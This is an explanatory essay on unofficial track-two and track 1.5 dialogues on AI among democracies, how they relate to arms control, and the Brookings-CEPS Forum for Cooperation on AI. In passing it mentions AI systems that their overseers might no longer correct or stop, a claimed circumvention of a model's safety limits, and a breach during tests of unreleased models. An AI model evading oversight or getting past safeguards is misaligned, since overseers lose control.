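# Track-two diplomacy on AI among democracies and its relation to arms control

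## What are track-two diplomacy and arms control?

Track-two diplomacy is unofficial dialogue on international problems among people who cannot commit a government, such as scholars, former officials and company staff. Arms control is restraint that states agree to on weapons or their use, usually with obligations that the parties can check. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met privately to discuss nuclear weapons, and their governments later signed treaties on some of the same subjects. The label "track two" has since spread to talks among allies, and groups from democratic countries now use it for their meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) and security. Diplomats call the countries in such groups "like-minded states", a loose term for democracies and their close partners, not all of which rank as full democracies.

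### Who is in the room

Track one is official diplomacy, conducted by ministers, diplomats and other officials who speak for their governments and can commit them. Talks between such officials are still track one when the setting is informal. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation that runs dialogues on nuclear and biological dangers, American and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 while hiking near Lake Geneva. They could take whatever they settled straight into an official negotiation.

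Participants in a track-two meeting speak in a personal capacity and can commit only themselves, though some may be close to ministers or generals. For example, NTI's dialogue on cyber threats to nuclear weapons brought together American and Russian specialists to write recommendations, but neither government was obliged to respond. For this reason, Jones (2015) regrets in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that the name includes the word "diplomacy". He writes that, with very rare exceptions, the people who do this are not diplomats.

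Governments have sometimes made clear that private citizens do not speak for them. The US Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 after a private citizen, Dr Logan, went to Paris to discuss French-American relations with the French government. Under the act, any citizen who, without authority, deals with a foreign government to influence it in a dispute with the United States can be fined or imprisoned for up to three years. George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State, recalls in the foreword to Jones's book that he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington did not endorse a track-two initiative.

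Track 1.5 lies between the two. Serving officials take part alongside outside experts, but they do not negotiate. They usually attend "in a private capacity", which lets an official try out an idea without making it government policy. In the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 to 2019, active officials and military officers met retired officials and think-tank experts on these terms.

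The term "track one-and-a-half", or track 1.5, came from Paul Dibb, then head of the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre at the Australian National University, and first referred to a seminar in Canberra in November 1994. According to the entry *Track One-and-a-Half* in *The Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon* (2007), some specialists in the region then used it for meetings whose agenda officials had set, and others for meetings where most participants were officials. Scholars still draw the boundaries between tracks differently. In *Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia*, Longhini and Zimmerman (2021) reserve track 1.5 for informal forums that non-state bodies organise with state backing, such as the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore. They also allow officials to take part in track two in an unofficial capacity.

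Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* nearly abandons the distinction. Founders Pledge is a philanthropic organisation that has funded dialogues between Americans and Chinese, and its interviews with organisers suggest that participants on both sides commonly brief their governments afterwards, even when no official was present. These dialogues may therefore be less unofficial than they appear. The presence of serving officials is still the most practical dividing line, because it can be checked against a participant list, whereas briefings and private instructions cannot.

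Under the Chatham House Rule, named after a foreign-policy institute in London, participants may use what they heard at a meeting but may not reveal who said it or who attended. A company scientist or a serving officer can then depart from the employer's line without being named in the press. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend a rule of this kind to organisers, but they treat secrecy about the guest list as a separate decision, since a dialogue with no visible participants may lose credibility. As a compromise, they suggest publishing some of the names. Because of the Rule, readers of a dialogue's report can judge its proposals on their merits but cannot tell whether a proposal came from a minister's adviser or a doctoral student, or how many people in the room disliked it.

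### From enemies to friends

The terms "track one" and "track two" go back to *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. Joseph Montville, a US foreign service officer, thought his colleagues were too quick to dismiss unofficial contacts. He called official diplomacy track one and unofficial attempts to resolve differences track two. He and William Davidson thought Americans and Russians could usefully discuss strategic arms limitation, among other subjects, so the term was connected with arms control from the beginning.

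Track-two diplomacy was practised before it had that name. In 1957 scientists met in the Nova Scotia town of Pugwash, in answer to a manifesto by Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others that called on the world's scientists to discuss ways of avoiding nuclear war. In 1960 the journalist Norman Cousins launched the Dartmouth Conferences between Americans and Soviets, whose organisers chose participants partly for their credibility with the administration of the day. When the Nobel committee awarded Pugwash the 1995 Peace Prize, it credited the group with groundwork for agreements from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) lists. A prize committee has little reason to understate a winner's role, and Founders Pledge cautions that self-promotion makes many claims of this kind hard to evaluate, though it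 finds the evidence strong for Pugwash's part in the 1963 treaty. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants stood closer to their government than the Americans did to theirs, and that at times the Americans knew more about the risks while the Soviets had better access to decision-makers.

Montville defined track-two diplomacy as informal contact, outside government channels, between people from "adversarial groups or nations", meant to help end the conflict. Middle East Quarterly's *Track-II Diplomacy* (2004) quotes a similar definition by two Palestinian and two Israeli veterans of such talks, who described discussions by "non-officials of conflicting parties" that clarify disputes and explore ways to settle them. They called talks "soft" when the aim was for participants to learn one another's views, and "hard" when the aim was to help start official negotiations.

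The classic method of track-two diplomacy is the problem-solving workshop. It grew out of an attempt in the mid-1960s by John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, to settle a boundary conflict between Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. A neutral facilitator, or "third party", invites a few people from each side who have connections with their own leaders. Participants have equal standing, even when their countries are unequal. The facilitator steers the group away from official positions and towards the causes of the conflict, and only then towards possible solutions. The workshops are meant to be repeated, because a group rarely gets as far as discussing solutions in one meeting.

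Jones writes that most track-two diplomacy tries to resolve conflicts, but some of it aims at regional security, and such dialogues "need to be understood in their own terms". In 2008 he proposed a broader definition that includes unofficial dialogue about new approaches to policy questions, even when the participants are not in conflict. Douglas and Stone (2015), in *The Informal Diplomacy of the Australian-American Leadership Dialogue*, use that definition to study a body that has brought together politicians, business people, journalists and scholars from two allied countries for more than two decades.

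The Australian American Leadership Dialogue, the case Douglas and Stone discuss, shows how track-two diplomacy changes when there is no conflict to resolve. Its organisers are advocates of the relationship, not a neutral third party, and its founder, Phil Scanlan, later became Australia's consul general in New York. Access was easy because both governments agreed from the start to send senior people. The aim is what Douglas and Stone call "relationship maintenance", or passing on a shared belief in the alliance to each new generation of leaders. The organisation's website now describes it as a track 1.5 initiative.

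Participants in such a dialogue still cannot commit a government. Scanlan himself wrote that managing official relations was "the exclusive responsibility of our elected governments", although Douglas and Stone regard the separation from policy as a "polite fiction". Success is harder to judge than in talks between enemies, where a common text probably means that positions have shifted. Friends who end in agreement may have begun in agreement, and the organisers may not have invited people who would have objected. The dialogue on military AI between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing still fits Montville's definition, but a meeting of Australian, Indian, Japanese and American experts on the same subject fits only the broader one.

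### Two meanings of arms control

Arms control also began as a theory about enemies. Its most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in a passage that Michael Krepon reprints in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that even potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting a war if one comes. They defined arms control as any military cooperation that serves those interests. They saw it as an enlargement of military strategy, so it did not have to mean fewer weapons.

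In a 1961 collection on arms control, Henry Kissinger urged both sides in the Cold War to build missile forces that could survive an attack. If each side could destroy the other's missiles by striking first, each would have a reason to strike quickly in a crisis. That reason disappears if both sides' missiles can survive. A disarmer, whose goal is to reduce or abolish weapons, would find this advice perverse. An arms controller could accept even an increase in some category of weapon if it made a crisis less dangerous, as Larsen and Wirtz (2009) explain in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*.

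Decades of negotiation between Washington and Moscow gave the public a narrower idea of arms control, as a formal treaty with inspections to check compliance and some means of enforcement. Larsen and Wirtz do not regard any of these as essential. Their best-known counterexample is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, in which American, Soviet and then Russian leaders announced matching cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without signing a treaty.

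The choice of definition matters for AI. Two rival governments that only promise each other to keep a human in charge of a weapon are practising arms control in the broad sense, but not in the narrow sense until somebody can check that they are keeping the promise. Under both definitions, arms control theory was developed for rivals. Larsen and Wirtz place arms control within the wider category of cooperative security, which covers measures that lower the risk of war without being directed at any particular state. They expect this kind of cooperation to go furthest among like-minded liberal democracies. Cooperative security may be the better name for much of what democracies agree among themselves.

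Verification is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. It was a central issue in the negotiations that led to the 1963 test ban. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, so each side needed a way to tell them apart from a distance. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet side disliked the idea. Scientists in the Pugwash network suggested "black boxes", seismic detectors that could work without foreign inspectors, and according to Founders Pledge both President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited them with a breakthrough. Nobody installed the boxes under the treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the parties could already detect, and left underground tests legal.

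A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that one side will misread the other, without limiting anybody's weapons. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries agreed to give one another advance notice of troop movements, so that an exercise would look less like the start of an invasion. They also accepted inspections, which shows that a measure can include checks even when it does not limit weapons. Fraser reports that military talks hosted by the EastWest Institute, a New York organisation, in 1984 helped to prepare the agreement. His source is the institute's own website, which may overstate its role.

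A non-binding declaration is a public statement of principles by governments that creates no legal obligation. In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. The statement did not require them to cut warheads or allow inspections. Other governments and the signatories' own citizens can still quote such a declaration back to the signatories.

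### The security questions that AI raises

Dialogues on AI and security return to a few dangers. Autonomous weapons could select and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. In nuclear command, software that helps leaders interpret a warning could mislead them when they have minutes to respond. Criminals, terrorists or states could misuse capable models to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) connects this worry with "cloud laboratories" that run experiments for remote customers. An AI system might also act in ways that the people responsible for it can no longer correct or stop. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because much of it runs inside other systems and the same model may serve a hospital and an army. Shaw, Herzog and Potter run a conference series on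 the subject and so have an interest in showing that official forums fall short, but events in 2026 lend that view some support. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February without a replacement. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year ended without agreement on a final document, and negotiators had by then deleted every mention of AI from the draft.

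## Why do democracies that already talk officially hold unofficial dialogues on AI?

Democracies already have many official forums for discussing AI. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 democracies met at Évian in France and hosted executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies at a working lunch. A week later the US State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that now has 24 signatories. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count several more such gatherings within about six weeks. Organisers of unofficial dialogues therefore have to explain what these add, and most existing explanations come from work on relations between hostile states. Founders Pledge, for example, lists seven ways track two might reduce risk, drawing its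 examples mainly from American dealings with the Soviet Union and China.

### Explanations written for rivals

Founders Pledge starts its argument with mistrust between states. In what scholars call the security dilemma, a state that feels unsafe arms itself, its rival takes this as hostility and arms too, and both end up less safe although neither meant harm. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet officials took continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as cover for a secret offensive programme, according to the Soviet defector Ken Alibek. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have corrected this misreading.

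Australia does not arm against the United States, so no such spiral arises between them. But allies do surprise one another. In *Historical Evolution of US-Japan Policy Dialogue and Study*, the Japan Center for International Exchange (JCIE), a Tokyo organisation that runs exchanges with Americans, says dialogue has an "advance warning function" because leaders on each side learn how the other is likely to react to a change of policy. JCIE blames misunderstandings and miscalculations for inflaming disputes over American bases in Japan around 2010, when the two countries agreed on most things. JCIE has an interest in more dialogue, but it also concedes that preventing confrontation has become less pressing now that neither side sees the other as a potential adversary.

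On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, surprised allies with a letter telling Anthropic that its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, would come under export controls everywhere outside the United States and for every foreign person inside it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) calls for Washington to work with trusted partners rather than "blindsiding allies".

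They got no warning from unofficial dialogue either. On 4 June a New York University centre gathered US officials, allied diplomats, industry and academics in Washington, under the Chatham House Rule, to discuss how allies could build AI together. The published summary, *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026), contains no hint of a cutoff. Probably nobody in the room knew. An administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have got round Mythos's safety limits, and participants in a dialogue could hardly have foreseen a decision of that sort. Dialogue is more useful for learning how allies will react. But *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), published on 1 June, had already described European fears that Washington might use a "kill switch" on American AI to force a diplomatic agreement, so American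 officials could have known how a cutoff would affect allied trust without attending a dialogue.

Unofficial dialogues between rivals do preparatory work for governments, and this role carries over relatively well to dialogues between allies. Founders Pledge calls the work a "diplomatic subsidy", by analogy with a theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research the legislators have no time for. This help lets legislators do more without changing what they want. Between rivals, the obstacle is usually what the governments want. The analogy fits allied governments rather well, because they often want much the same thing but lack the staff to work out the details.

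The Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), a series of dialogues that connects the Brookings Institution with the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, discusses technical questions that ministers are unlikely to spend time on. Before its meeting of 23 July 2026, the organisers sent participants a digest of the summer's summits and of new American and European policy. Participants then discussed how AI incidents are reported. They saw a risk that different methods in different places would make it impossible to compare reports, which a shared reporting system would need to do.

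Founders Pledge also values dialogues for the experts they train. AI specialists are scarce in Western governments, and those who also understand a foreign government are scarcer. American officials seem to recognise the shortage, since President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security proposes a reserve of specialists from private industry. Dialogues among allies can bring together people who later become influential. The guests at the first Shimoda Conference, an unofficial meeting of Americans and Japanese in 1967, included Yasuhiro Nakasone, later prime minister of Japan, and Donald Rumsfeld, later US secretary of defence. According to JCIE's *Shimoda Conference Series*, the conference led to a parliamentary exchange the next year. But organisers tend to invite people whose careers are already rising, so the later success of participants is weak evidence that the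 meetings made them more capable.

In Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), Peter Jones describes an "Autonomy Dilemma" in choosing participants. Well-connected people can get a hearing from officials but tend to think as officials do, while independent ones bring fresher ideas that officials don't trust. The problem is probably worse among friendly countries than among rivals, since their participants may agree before they meet.

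Unofficial dialogues can also keep discussion of a subject going when political support for it fades. Founders Pledge describes a hypothetical case in which an American president loses office just as talks on a dangerous technology are making progress, and the successor has no interest in them. Unofficial participants continue the discussions, joined by officials who have just lost their jobs, so diplomats do not have to start over four years later. Allies seldom stop talking altogether, but their relations do cool. After a new Japanese government and Washington fell out over the relocation of the Futenma base in Okinawa, about 70 lawmakers, intellectuals and business leaders met in Tokyo to discuss how to repair relations, The Japan Times (2011) reported. The meeting, called the New Shimoda Conference, revived a series that had lapsed in 1994.

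American AI policy has changed within a single administration as well as between administrations. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded and replaced the one President Biden had issued. According to Kerry, the same administration went within a few weeks from opposing any regulation of AI to voluntary reviews of new models before release, and then to shutting down the most advanced ones. An unofficial group cannot prevent such changes, but FCAI's July meeting at least let Europeans and Americans compare the results a few weeks later without either government having to defend them.

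Two of Founders Pledge's explanations for unofficial dialogues do not apply between friendly democracies. The first is that the dialogues can raise neglected dangers with governments. Founders Pledge considers this the strongest case for them, partly because a foundation cannot easily pay for policy advocacy inside China. In a democracy, it can fund a think tank instead. The second is that the dialogues can serve as an emergency back channel. In 2020, according to a former US official whom Founders Pledge interviewed, Chinese officers who feared an American attack signalled their alarm through unofficial dialogues, and the Pentagon called Beijing to calm them. Officials in Canberra and London do not need reassurance that the United States won't attack them.

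### What AI adds

When two allied governments discuss a new weapon, at least one usually knows how it works, but a few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Participants at the July FCAI meeting complained that outsiders see little of how these companies manage risk internally, beyond published safety frameworks and "model cards", which describe a model and its tests. They suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators.

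Officials can question companies directly, and the US government's testing centre has agreements with five leading developers to do so, but an unofficial meeting can add engineers who would never join a national delegation. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues recommend inviting the teams that build models rather than a company's policy staff in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025–26 student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The experts they surveyed ranked companies lowest of all actors on qualities such as transparency and accountability, but acknowledged that governance needs their expertise. A student survey is thin evidence, but it illustrates well the difficulty of relying on the knowledge of the people others trust least.

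Unofficial settings also let officials test a position without formally taking it. One of Founders Pledge's interviewees spoke of "trial balloons", ideas that officials ask outsiders to float so that they can watch the reaction. The New York University roundtable offered a chance to test a position. Participants described an American scheme that would give chosen suppliers of a "full stack" of AI technology, from chips to applications, faster export licences, financing and help with sales. Allied firms could supply parts of the stack. Proposals were due at the end of June, so a diplomat who disliked the terms could say so in time without lodging a complaint on behalf of a government. Kennedy and colleagues do not say who made which remarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether any diplomat objected.

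The Commerce Department's letter came eight days later. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said that the thinking behind the export programme no longer mattered to the people making decisions. Officials at a dialogue may describe their own programme accurately and still mislead allies about what their government will do, because another department may be about to undo that programme.

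Jones writes that unofficial talks occupy a grey area between what governments will discuss and what they know they must discuss. Governments often find it difficult to meet their enemies. John Major told the House of Commons that talking to the IRA "would turn my stomach" after his government had opened secret contacts with it through intermediaries. Allies can meet freely, but some subjects embarrass them, including whether the United States is still reliable.

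That subject came up on 16 June 2026 at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where policy specialists met under the Chatham House Rule to discuss a report on AI safety. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, some wanted "middle powers" such as Canada to form a bloc apart from Washington and Beijing. One advocate, back from California, said that staff at American AI companies doubted their own government was a "reliable, good-faith actor". The remark is hearsay about unnamed people, but no British or Canadian diplomat could have made it on the record that week, while the G7 leaders were meeting at Évian. A journalist was in the room, so the organisers presumably did not mind the general mood being reported.

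National AI rules give allies another, perhaps better, reason to talk. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers, although the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems by 16 months. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. The EU's privacy law spread abroad partly because firms found it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) discusses the argument that the AI Act may not spread in the same way, because AI compliance is "divisible": a company can apply European rules only to what it offers in Europe. If so, no single set of rules will prevail, and someone has to work out which requirements are compatible. Regulators can do some of this themselves,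 as New York and California have done in defining an AI incident. This is harder for the EU, because the US federal government has no regulator with matching powers for it to consult.

The smaller allies have more at stake because they use American models and cannot build their own. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Merchant (2026) reports that the United States and China released 73 leading AI models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. Australia could store copies of American models on its own machines, but without updates they would fall steadily behind. Companies also limit access. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms through Project Glasswing. Australian organisations gained access later, and Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain about the arrangement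 well before the June embargo.

A dependent ally therefore has to deal with both Washington and the companies, and it may be useful to meet them together. Merchant nonetheless recommends hard bargaining. She wants Australia to seek written commitments from the US government, the AI companies and the data-centre operators, and to back its requests with things Americans need, such as processed gallium and land and energy for computing. A track-two dialogue can't supply the commitments or the resources, but it may help Australians find out which commitments are conceivable before ministers ask for them.

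Even then, assurances become outdated. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns American efforts to reassure adversaries, warns that diplomacy may reveal a state's present aims but poorly predict how it will act once it has overwhelming power. The paper's partial remedy is to keep talking so that the evidence stays current. An ally that relies on one country's AI models faces a milder form of the same problem.

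### When a telephone call is enough

Democracies that already talk through embassies, intelligence links and ministers who know each other well may still find unofficial dialogue useful for exploring ideas "without committing anyone to anything". Shultz came to see this use after he left office. As secretary of state, he had disowned some unofficial initiatives for fear that they would confuse the official message, a risk when former officials share their own opinions.

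The way the June embargo ended supports the sceptics. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes several weeks of direct discussions between Anthropic and the administration, and mentions no track-two dialogue. On 27 June the government let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs, Lutnick had used an official channel, the G7 summit, to propose privileged access to the newest models for "trusted partners", an offer only a government could make.

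The US-China case is different because officials there had no habit of discussing AI with each other, whereas G7 officials already did so. A participant in the US-China dialogues told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI would probably not have reached the agreed results of the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023 without track two, which had to "set the table". Participants tend to see their own dialogues as influential, however.

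Governments could telephone each other on 12 June, but the allies were still surprised. A call helps only if the caller realises there is something to discuss. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance in 2013, recalls that the White House at first treated the affair only as a national security matter. President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry says he upset people by insisting that the damage to American companies abroad belonged in the discussion. Even inside the government, he had trouble getting colleagues to understand how they sounded to allies.

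Edwin Reischauer, a Harvard historian of Japan, made a similar complaint in 1960, when huge demonstrations in Japan against the security treaty with the United States caught Americans unprepared. He described a "broken dialogue" and argued that American policymakers had missed the change in Japanese politics because they spoke only with government officials and the Tokyo elite. His argument supports unofficial dialogue only if the dialogue reaches people whom officials do not already meet, so a roundtable of officials, diplomats, company representatives and professors in Washington would not have satisfied him.

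## How does a standing dialogue between officials and experts work?

The Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) founded the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) in 2019 as an exchange among Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Serving officials take part, which makes it a track 1.5 dialogue. According to CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report* (2021), the roundtables began in June 2020, and by October 2021 the forum had held nine and expanded to include Australia, Japan and Singapore. Participants discussed incident reporting at the July 2026 meeting. The forum is unusually easy to follow from outside because its organisers publish a numbered list of meetings, summaries of the discussions and long reports.

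The forum is also a standing dialogue because it kept meeting long after its first report came out. Brookings counts "hundreds of participants" at the first nine roundtables. The forum met four times a year from 2023 to 2025, less often than at the start. Its 29th dialogue took place on 31 March 2026, and it met at least twice more by the end of July.

In the forum's first report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) use a scale of regulatory cooperation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The scale runs from exchanging information to harmonisation through a supranational body. They put FCAI at the information end and call it a "very light" exchange. Brookings now promises more, "concrete, actionable solutions to shared global challenges", but the earlier description fits better because officials learn what other governments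 are planning without taking on any obligations.

### One cycle, step by step

The organisers first choose a subject, often from the official calendar. In November 2024 the forum discussed AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, shortly before those institutes held their first network meeting in San Francisco. (The forum's list misprints the year as 2025.) In May 2025 it discussed the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. Current events take priority over longer-term plans. The 2021 report ended with seven subjects for future meetings, but two of them, the risks and opportunities of dealing with China and the design of an AI trade agreement, were not the subject of any meeting between October 2022 and March 2026.

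Invitations then go to "high-level" officials of the seven governments and to people from companies, universities and civil society. The closed meetings have no public guest list, but public events give some idea of who takes part. Officials from Australia, Canada and the United States joined the panel when Brookings launched the 2021 report that October, according to Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*. The programme from Brookings (2021) also lists Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, and Rumman Chowdhury, who held a similar post at Twitter.

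The forum's organisers have experience in government. Cameron Kerry, one of its leaders, is a former acting commerce secretary, and Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the 2021 report with him, once negotiated trade agreements for Australia. They probably find it easy to get officials to take part, and Jones's "Autonomy Dilemma" applies to them as much as to their guests. There are also financial ties. In 2021 Brookings listed the US State Department, IBM, Google and Microsoft among its donors, while stating that no donation influenced the findings.

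Before a meeting, participants receive a briefing guide with a reading list and questions. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the guide for the dialogue of 26 April 2026, which was about a draft report called *Decoding AI Governance*. The draft proposed ways to sort the growing number of AI laws, standards and principles. One was to separate "anchors", the basic texts on which others build, from "hooks", the later rules that attach to them. In the guide, participants were asked to name three texts that act, or should act, as anchors.

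The drafters gave a short presentation, and the group, which included serving officials, then critiqued the draft much as peer reviewers would. Participants wanted the drafters to update the tools continually, since the landscape can change within a week, and to add a view by sector for fields such as health care and finance. They also warned against "anchor inflation", meaning that if too many texts count as basic, the word stops being useful.

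The discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, so the published summaries report arguments without naming the speakers. In April one participant argued that technical standards are strong because they are not political, and that writing human rights into them would weaken the agreement they depend on. Another replied that standards must take account of human rights law.

With only seven governments taking part, anonymity can be weak. In the April summary, "one government official" describes a hands-off approach to regulation, and the next paragraph gives Singapore as an example. A reader will guess that the official was from Singapore, perhaps wrongly. Officials who know this may well speak less freely than the Rule is meant to allow.

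According to the 2021 report, its view of how far cooperation could go draws on both the roundtables and individual interviews with participants. An official can presumably be franker with a former colleague than in front of six other governments. The interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much they shaped the recommendations.

The last step is publication. The summary of the July 2026 dialogue came out in under three weeks, while the April one took almost twelve. The longer reports are the responsibility of their authors, and participants do not sign them. Officials therefore don't have to clear the text with their ministries, which would be slow and would remove anything interesting. But this also means that when a report addresses a recommendation to "FCAI governments", those governments have not agreed to it. Nadine Dorries, then the British minister for digital affairs,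 called the 2021 report "excellent" at its launch, but that did not mean she had adopted any of it.

On the project's Brookings home page, *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers write that many ideas from the dialogues appear in the forum's reports. The forum's leaders also bring their own ideas to the dialogues. In May 2024 they presented the group with a "recipe for global governance" of AI, which compared a network of existing bodies with a single new international one. In February 2025 they published a report in favour of the network, and the April 2026 meeting on anchors and hooks built on that report. The group may have changed the leaders' minds on some points, but the idea seems to have begun with the leaders.

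The forum later takes some subjects to a wider audience. In July 2025 it discussed "sovereign AI", the effort by countries to build their own AI capacity. Three months later Brookings ran a public conference for the forum in Washington, which lasted most of a day and covered American AI exports and other countries' sovereign AI ambitions.

### The recommendations of 2021

The October 2021 report makes 15 recommendations, ten on regulation. It recommends that governments commit to considering international cooperation whenever they draft AI policy, at first in separate declarations and eventually in a joint one. They should agree on what responsible AI requires, how to define AI, the outline of a system for grading risk, and which uses to prohibit ("redlines"). They should work together sector by sector, starting where regulators have long experience, such as in health care and finance. They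 should also share what they learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. The rest of the ten cover governments' own use of AI, accountability (including audits of AI systems), and the effect of data rules on research.

Four more recommendations concern technical standards. Kerry and colleagues wanted standards bodies to wait until a technology is mature enough to standardise, and wanted governments to pay for more academics and companies to attend. They noted that the World Trade Organization's agreement on standards covers only goods, although AI standards will apply mainly to services, and asked for new trade rules to cover services. They also recommended that the seven encourage Chinese participation in standards bodies and agree on consequences for anyone who uses those bodies to stall the work.

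The report's final recommendation is large joint research projects on problems such as climate change or disease, with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as one model. According to the report, such a project would force governments to settle practical differences over AI rules that they could otherwise leave unresolved.

A common definition of AI was recommended because a law on AI applies only to what it defines as AI, so a product could be regulated in Brussels but not in Ottawa. The seven definitions in 2021 differed. A Canadian directive covered technology for tasks that would ordinarily take "biological brainpower", while the EU's draft AI Act covered software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex.

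Kerry and colleagues preferred a broad definition of AI that names no technique. A narrow one, for instance one limited to machine learning, would aim the rules at the techniques that worry regulators most. But it would age badly, and because developers increasingly mix techniques in one system, a firm could design a system to fall outside it. They started from an OECD expert group's text, which describes, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. They also saw a reason to hurry, because the EU was still debating its law and governments can align definitions more easily before their legislatures have voted.

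A broad definition covers a lot of harmless software, so regulators need a way to focus on what is dangerous. The report therefore supported a risk-based approach, in which a developer's duties grow with the risk of the use. If governments grade risks in similar ways, developers do not have to adapt to every market separately. For uses whose risks no safeguard can reduce enough, the report suggested a ban, or a moratorium while experts study the matter. The EU's draft already listed such uses, including voice-operated toys that encourage children to do dangerous things, "social scoring" of citizens by governments, and some remote biometric identification in public places. The report proposed that governments start with a short list of redlines, such as social scoring, and add to it as agreement grew.

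The hard part is deciding what to ban. Kerry and colleagues concede that plenty of consumer products manipulate behaviour somewhat without deserving a ban. The governments also weigh risk differently. American guidance of 2020 told agencies to ask whether expected harm exceeded expected benefit, while the European draft aimed to protect fundamental rights, which are harder to weigh against benefits. Social scoring avoids this dispute because the report associates the practice with China and the seven governments were unlikely to be planning it. They could have agreed on that redline quickly, but it would have restrained them very little.

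### What the forum discusses and what it leaves out

The early roundtables compared national AI policies and discussed research, standards, definitions and ways of assessing risk. By October 2022 the group was discussing legislation, including Canada's AI bill and the EU's planned conformity assessments, which check whether a product meets the law's requirements. That December the group reviewed progress on the 2021 recommendations, though the published summary does not list any. It began discussing generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in May 2023.

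From the autumn of 2023 the forum spent much of its time on the official bodies that governments were creating or adapting to deal with AI, such as the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety institutes and new UN initiatives. It also looked beyond its members, with a meeting on African AI strategies in February 2024 and one on Latin America a year later. Since mid-2025 its subjects have been largely economic, including the electricity and water that data centres consume and why advances in AI have not brought broad economic gains.

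The dialogue has dealt with security only marginally. In the 2021 report, Kerry and colleagues noted that NATO and other security organisations were discussing AI, and called national security "beyond the scope of our work". They also left information security to another forum because they considered it broad enough for its own dialogues. They did ask the seven to cooperate on export controls and on screening foreign investment, to make it harder for undemocratic governments to obtain certain AI technologies. The two 2024 meetings on safety institutes came somewhat closer to security, because those institutes examine models' dangerous capabilities.

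By July 2026 participants were discussing biological risks and cyberattacks. One called the risks inside AI companies more alarming after OpenAI's tests of unreleased models led to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants also noted that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, wanted reassurance about access to American models after Washington's hold on Fable 5.

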